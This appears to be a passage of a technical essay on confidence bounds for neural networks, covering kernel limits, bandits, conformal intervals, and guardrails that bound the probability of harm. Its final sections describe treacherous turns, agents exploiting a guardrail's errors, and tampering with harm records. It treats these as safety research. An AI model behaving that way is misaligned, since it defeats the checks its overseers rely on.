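where g(x) is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights. As long as this approximation holds, the network is a linear model with features g(x), and its kernel is k(x, x') = ⟨g(x), g(x')⟩. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced this kernel and proved that it stays constant during training if the layers are infinitely wide. When the initial output is zero, training on squared error to the end then gives kernel regression, and a penalty λ‖θ − θ_0‖² turns it into kernel ridge regression.

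In a very wide layer, the features g(x) barely change because many units share each change in the output. If the output is the sum of m units' contributions divided by √m, each unit's weights need to move only by about 1/√m to change the output by 1.

Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2022), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits*, use this link to give an error bar for a trained network of finite width m. It multiplies a predictive width, computed from the gradients g(x), by

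B + 2σ√(ln(1/δ)) + (a term for unfinished training) + C√(t³/(λm)),

and then adds a small term of order t/(λm). The first two terms are those of a kernel error bar for inputs fixed in advance, with B now limiting the norm of f* under the neural tangent kernel. The theorem accordingly requires inputs that are independent of the noise, which excludes most sequential experiments. The constant C is unspecified. If C = λ = 1, bringing the last term down to 0.1 with 1,000 data points takes a width of 100 billion.

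Other proofs need even wider networks. *Neural Thompson Sampling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) allows adaptively chosen inputs and gives an explicit width requirement, whose leading term grows like the 13th power of the number of rounds. For two layers and 1,000 rounds, with the unspecified constant set to 1, the required width is about 10⁵². The paper's experiments worked well with a width of 100, and it attributes the discrepancy to the limits of current theory. Both theorems also require the kernel matrix of all the options offered in any round to be invertible, which fails if the same input appears twice.

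Adaptively chosen inputs also widen the bars for networks. The most common unit, the ReLU, outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. For ReLU networks with d-dimensional inputs, the best bound on γ_t that Salgia and colleagues cite is of order t^((d−1)/d), ignoring logarithmic factors. At d = 10, a hundredfold increase in data then multiplies the average adaptive bar by up to 6.3. With fixed inputs, the average bar shrinks only to 79% of its former width. *Neural Contextual Bandits without Regret* (Kassraie and Krause, 2021) avoids the adaptive bar by grouping the data so that the inputs in each group are independent of its noise. This gives regret of order T^0.95 at d = 10. Smoother units do better, and Salgia and colleagues get T^0.82 for units that output the cube of a positive input.

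### What changes when the network learns its features

*On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) tested whether networks of realistic size behave like kernel methods. One test measured how much the gradients change when the weights move, on a scale where 0 means a perfectly linear network and the theory needs at most ½. For a two-layer network with 16 data points, the value stayed above ½ even at a width of ten million. For a ten-layer image network with 400 training images, it was many orders of magnitude too high, and it rose with more data. Staying at or below ½ is a sufficient condition for one training method to converge quickly, so exceeding it doesn't prove that a network is far from its kernel limit. But the weights of the image networks moved a long way during training, even at widths beyond those in common use.

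Wenger and colleagues then ran bandit algorithms with the multiplier that the theory prescribes. The multiplier grew so quickly that the algorithms did almost nothing but explore, and they often did no better than random choice. Raising the width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference. Small constant multipliers worked best, but the user could find the right constant only by trial and error. Because the experiment measured regret, it shows that the theoretical error bars are too wide to be useful but doesn't show that they are wrong.

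The proof of the self-normalised inequality also fails when a network learns its features, because the features then depend on the noise. Suppose 100 errors are each +1 or −1 and the model has a single feature, which is +1 or −1 at each input. If the user fixes the feature in advance, the inequality with λ = σ = 1 limits the sum of error times feature to 32.7 in absolute value, as for the constant kernel. If training sets the feature using the outputs, the feature can match the sign of every error, and the sum then reaches 100.

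### Error bars on frozen features

Splitting the data avoids this problem. The user trains the network on one part, freezes every layer except the last, and fits the last layer by ridge regression on the other part. Ridge regression on frozen features is an exact case of kernel ridge regression (*Accuracy Is Not Value*, 2026), so the earlier error bars apply at any network width. The confidence regions in *Distribution-Free Confidence Ellipsoids for Ridge Regression with PAC Bounds* (Szentpéteri and Csáji, 2026) are another option for a linear last layer. They require the noise to be independent and symmetric about zero, but its level can be unknown.

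The guarantee now requires the function f* to be close to a weighted sum of the features, with a norm of at most B, and the user can't verify this from the data. A feature map can also make unfamiliar inputs look familiar. If a network trained on dry roads gives a snowy road nearly the same features as a dry one, s_t(x) is small on snow and the bar is narrow, although the braking distance is very different.

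*AmbiModBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how cells respond to genetic changes, includes a theorem that makes this dependence explicit. Suppose the response changes by at most L per unit of distance between feature vectors. Two functions can then agree at every training point and still differ by 2L times the distance from a new point to its nearest training point. The theorem assumes that the features are given and L is finite. If two inputs with different responses have the same features, no finite L exists.

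*Ridge Boosting is Both Robust and Efficient* (2025) uses simulations to test confidence intervals when the data shift. With ordinary kernel ridge regression, 95% intervals for an average slope missed too often on all three test distributions, including the one that matched the training data. Fitting a second ridge regression to the residuals of the first gave good coverage with 300 data points. The second fit reduces shrinkage, so if one fit shrinks a component of f* by 1/8, two fits shrink it by only 1/64. These intervals rely on large-sample theory and use no network features.

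A 2026 test with neural networks used conformal intervals instead of ridge-type bars. *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (2026) concerns networks that stand in for a slow physics code, which predicts instabilities at the edge of a fusion plasma. The target coverage was 90%:

| Test data | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as training | Standard calibration | 89.9% coverage |
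| Plasma shapes shifted, overlapping the training data | Standard calibration | 89.0% coverage |
| Plasma shapes shifted, overlapping the training data | Weighted calibration | 91.1% coverage, 7.7% of intervals infinite |
| Plasma shapes outside the training range | Weighted calibration | 99.7% of intervals infinite |

An infinite interval always contains the true value, but it gives the operator no information. The overlapping shift was mild, so the second row is only weak evidence that standard calibration still works under larger shifts.

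### A bound at the trained weights

Abbasi-Yadkori, whose 2012 thesis contains the standard kernel bar, has since worked on networks that learn their features. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Pointwise confidence estimation in the non-linear ℓ²-regularized least squares*, need neither a wide network nor a split of the data. They assume fixed inputs and independent Gaussian noise, and take θ̂ to be any local minimum of

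Σᵢ (f(x_i; θ) − y_i)² + λ‖θ‖².

(They average the squared errors, so their λ is this one divided by t.)

The proof asks how the prediction responds when one output changes. At a minimum the gradient of the objective is zero. Differentiating this condition with respect to y_i gives the change in the weights as H⁻¹g(x_i), where H is half the matrix of second derivatives of the objective and g now denotes the gradient at the trained weights. The prediction at x therefore changes at the rate

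hᵢ = g(x)ᵀH⁻¹g(x_i).

In a linear model these are exactly the weights h_t(x) of ridge regression. An inequality due to Pisier states that a differentiable function of Gaussian variables stays close to its mean if its gradient is small. For one input x chosen in advance, it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x; θ̂) − E f(x; θ̂)| ≤ σ√( (π²/2) ln(2/δ) · E‖h‖² ) + (a term of order 1/t).

Apart from the last term, this is the textbook noise allowance multiplied by π/2 ≈ 1.57, with an average over the noise because the weights now depend on the noise. The last term contains two constants that describe how much ‖h‖² varies, and the user has to assume their values.

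Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori describe the bound as very large far from the training data. Whether this is true depends on how thinly the data cover the new input's features. Take a linear model with λ = 1 and a feature vector of length 1, and let v be the amount of data in its direction:

| Data in this direction, v | Size of the noise weights, ‖h‖ | Predictive width, s_t(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
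| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The noise weights are largest where data are sparse, but they fall to zero where there are no data. For linear models, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori replace ‖h‖ with a larger quantity proportional to s_t(x), which keeps growing as the data thin out. A small λ also helps, because even a trace of data in a direction can then produce a wide interval. At λ = 0.00001, the noise weights reach a size of 158 where v = λ.

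The bound also covers the average prediction over repeated draws of the noise, not f*(x). It leaves out the bias, so the user doesn't need B, but a narrow interval can miss f* where there are no data. The proof assumes that the trained weights vary smoothly with the noise. If a tiny change in one output leads training to a different minimum, the prediction jumps, and the derivative doesn't capture the jump.

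In the experiments, f* was a random function from a Matérn model and the noise had standard deviation 0.1. The training inputs came from a standard Gaussian distribution, with all points removed from a central box between −0.5 and 0.5 in each coordinate. With one input dimension, the plotted intervals widen inside the gap and at the edges, while bootstrap intervals stay too narrow. In higher dimensions Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori measured coverage against a target of 99%:

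| Input dimension | Data points | New bound | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 99.6% | 62.3% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 89.8% | 56.6% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 96.0% | 82.8% |
| 10 | 20,000 | 89.6% | 83.0% |
| 100 | 100 | 84.4% | 31.2% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 79.6% | 42.2% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 96.0% | 59.2% |
| 100 | 20,000 | 94.4% | 60.8% |

The new bound beat the bootstrap in all eight settings but missed its target in seven. The missing bias term is a likely reason, and the two assumed constants, both set to 1, may be another. The bootstrap was also at a disadvantage because it used only ten resamples. Even if the true value behaved like an eleventh resample, it would fall between the smallest and largest of the ten only 82% of the time.

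These figures provide almost no evidence about distribution shift, because the test inputs came from the full Gaussian distribution, and in ten dimensions only about 0.007% of that distribution lies inside the box. So the one-dimensional plots are the only real test of the gap.

### Why AI safety researchers want such guarantees

A system can behave well in every test and still fail in use, where the inputs are different. One worry is inner alignment, the problem of ensuring that a trained system pursues the goal its training rewarded and not another goal that led to the same behaviour during training. LessWrong's wiki page *distributional shifts* (largely written by Abram Demski in August 2022, according to the Alignment Forum's revision log) considers how loss bounds might seem to solve much of inner alignment if they held at finite times, without i.i.d. data, and for a large and highly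 capable class of hypotheses.

The page then gives Solomonoff induction as a counterexample to this conclusion. This idealised predictor weighs all computable hypotheses by their simplicity. It has such bounds, but a harmful hypothesis can still make the same predictions as a harmless one until a wrong answer would be catastrophic, which is known as a treacherous turn.

A simpler predictor shows how a valid loss bound can permit a catastrophic mistake. Suppose the predictor takes a weighted vote among hypotheses that each answer yes or no to every question, and it drops any hypothesis that errs. The correct hypothesis starts with 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the total weight. Every mistaken vote removes at least half of the remaining weight, so the predictor makes at most 100 mistakes, whatever the order or dependence of the data. But the bound does not limit when those mistakes happen, and one of them may be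 catastrophic.

A kernel error bar is stronger in this respect because it limits the error at each input. Let f*(x) be the harm that a system causes in situation x. A treacherous turn then corresponds to the function r, which is zero at every measured input, so only the norm bound B limits how much of it f* may contain. If testers never reproduce the dangerous situation, a correct bar is wide there, and a cautious decision rule forbids the action.

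### Bounds on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, want a guardrail to be able to compute a limit on the probability of harm before each action. They argue that tests and governance measures that find no bad behaviour still offer no guarantee, because nobody can test every possible input and output.

The theorem assumes a countable list of theories of the world, one of which is true and has positive prior weight. Bayes' rule updates the weights as data arrive, and for i.i.d. data, the weight of the true theory tends to 1. After enough data, the true probability of harm is at most the probability predicted by the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted probability of harm. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, so it gives no guarantee at any given sample size.

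The result for non-i.i.d. data holds at every step. One divided by the weight of the true theory is a supermartingale, so by Ville's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight never falls below δ times its prior value. The guardrail can keep a list of every theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all likelier theories. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, the true theory stays on the list at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest probability of harm that any listed theory predicts is then an upper limit on the true probability, for all steps and actions at once. Flynn and Reeb's bound also takes the worst case over the functions that the data have not ruled out.

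With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.005%, so a theory with a weight of 0.01% can still block an action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a ten-option bandit with 1,024 possible reward rules. The bandit explodes and ends the run if a reward exceeds a threshold. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. The guardrail's upper limit on harm probability was still above the true value most of the time, but mainly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a 50% chance of explosion, the limit was usually too low.

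A guardrail that knew the true probabilities also failed when it tolerated a 10% risk per action, because 25 such actions have a 93% chance of causing an explosion. In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the weights of the theories. Bengio and colleagues list the network's errors as an open problem, including the danger that an agent learns to exploit them.

### A rich class makes the bar wide

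Bounds that hold at finite times without the i.i.d. assumption exist for both kernels and lists of theories. The third condition, a highly capable class, is harder to meet. If the true theory has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, then α must be below about 4 × 10⁻³². A hundred bits encode about twelve characters of plain text, and a theory of a realistic environment would need far more.

Data can still remove theories that predict badly. If the true theory and a rival start with equal weight, and the true theory's log probability for each observation is on average 0.1 higher, the rival loses its veto after about 700 observations. A rival whose predictions differ only in situations that have not occurred keeps its veto indefinitely.

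For ReLU networks in the kernel limit, the error bar can shrink very slowly as data is added. With 1,000 input dimensions and fixed inputs, the worst-case rate implies that a millionfold increase in data narrows the average bar by less than 1%. Real inputs may vary along far fewer directions, and Zhang and colleagues show that the bar then shrinks faster. But an unfamiliar input may not share the structure of the inputs seen so far.

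### Measuring the right quantity

An error bar covers the mean of the process that generated the outputs, including any bias in that process. Suppose people rate a chatbot's answers between 0 and 1 and overrate confident answers by 0.3. With 10,000 ratings of one type of confident answer, the closed-form bar of Flynn and Reeb can be as narrow as ±0.02. It correctly bounds the average rating, but the actual quality is 0.3 lower, and more ratings only narrow the bar around the wrong value.

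Bengio and colleagues analyse the same problem for harm. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, the two make identical predictions, so their relative weight never changes. If the recording fails, the data match the second theory, and the first, which is correct, loses weight.

The cautious list gives partial protection. With a small enough α, both theories very probably stay on it until the first failure. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the correct theory, the guardrail can reject the action that would corrupt them. This works only if, before any tampering has happened, some theory on the list predicts that the action would lead to it.
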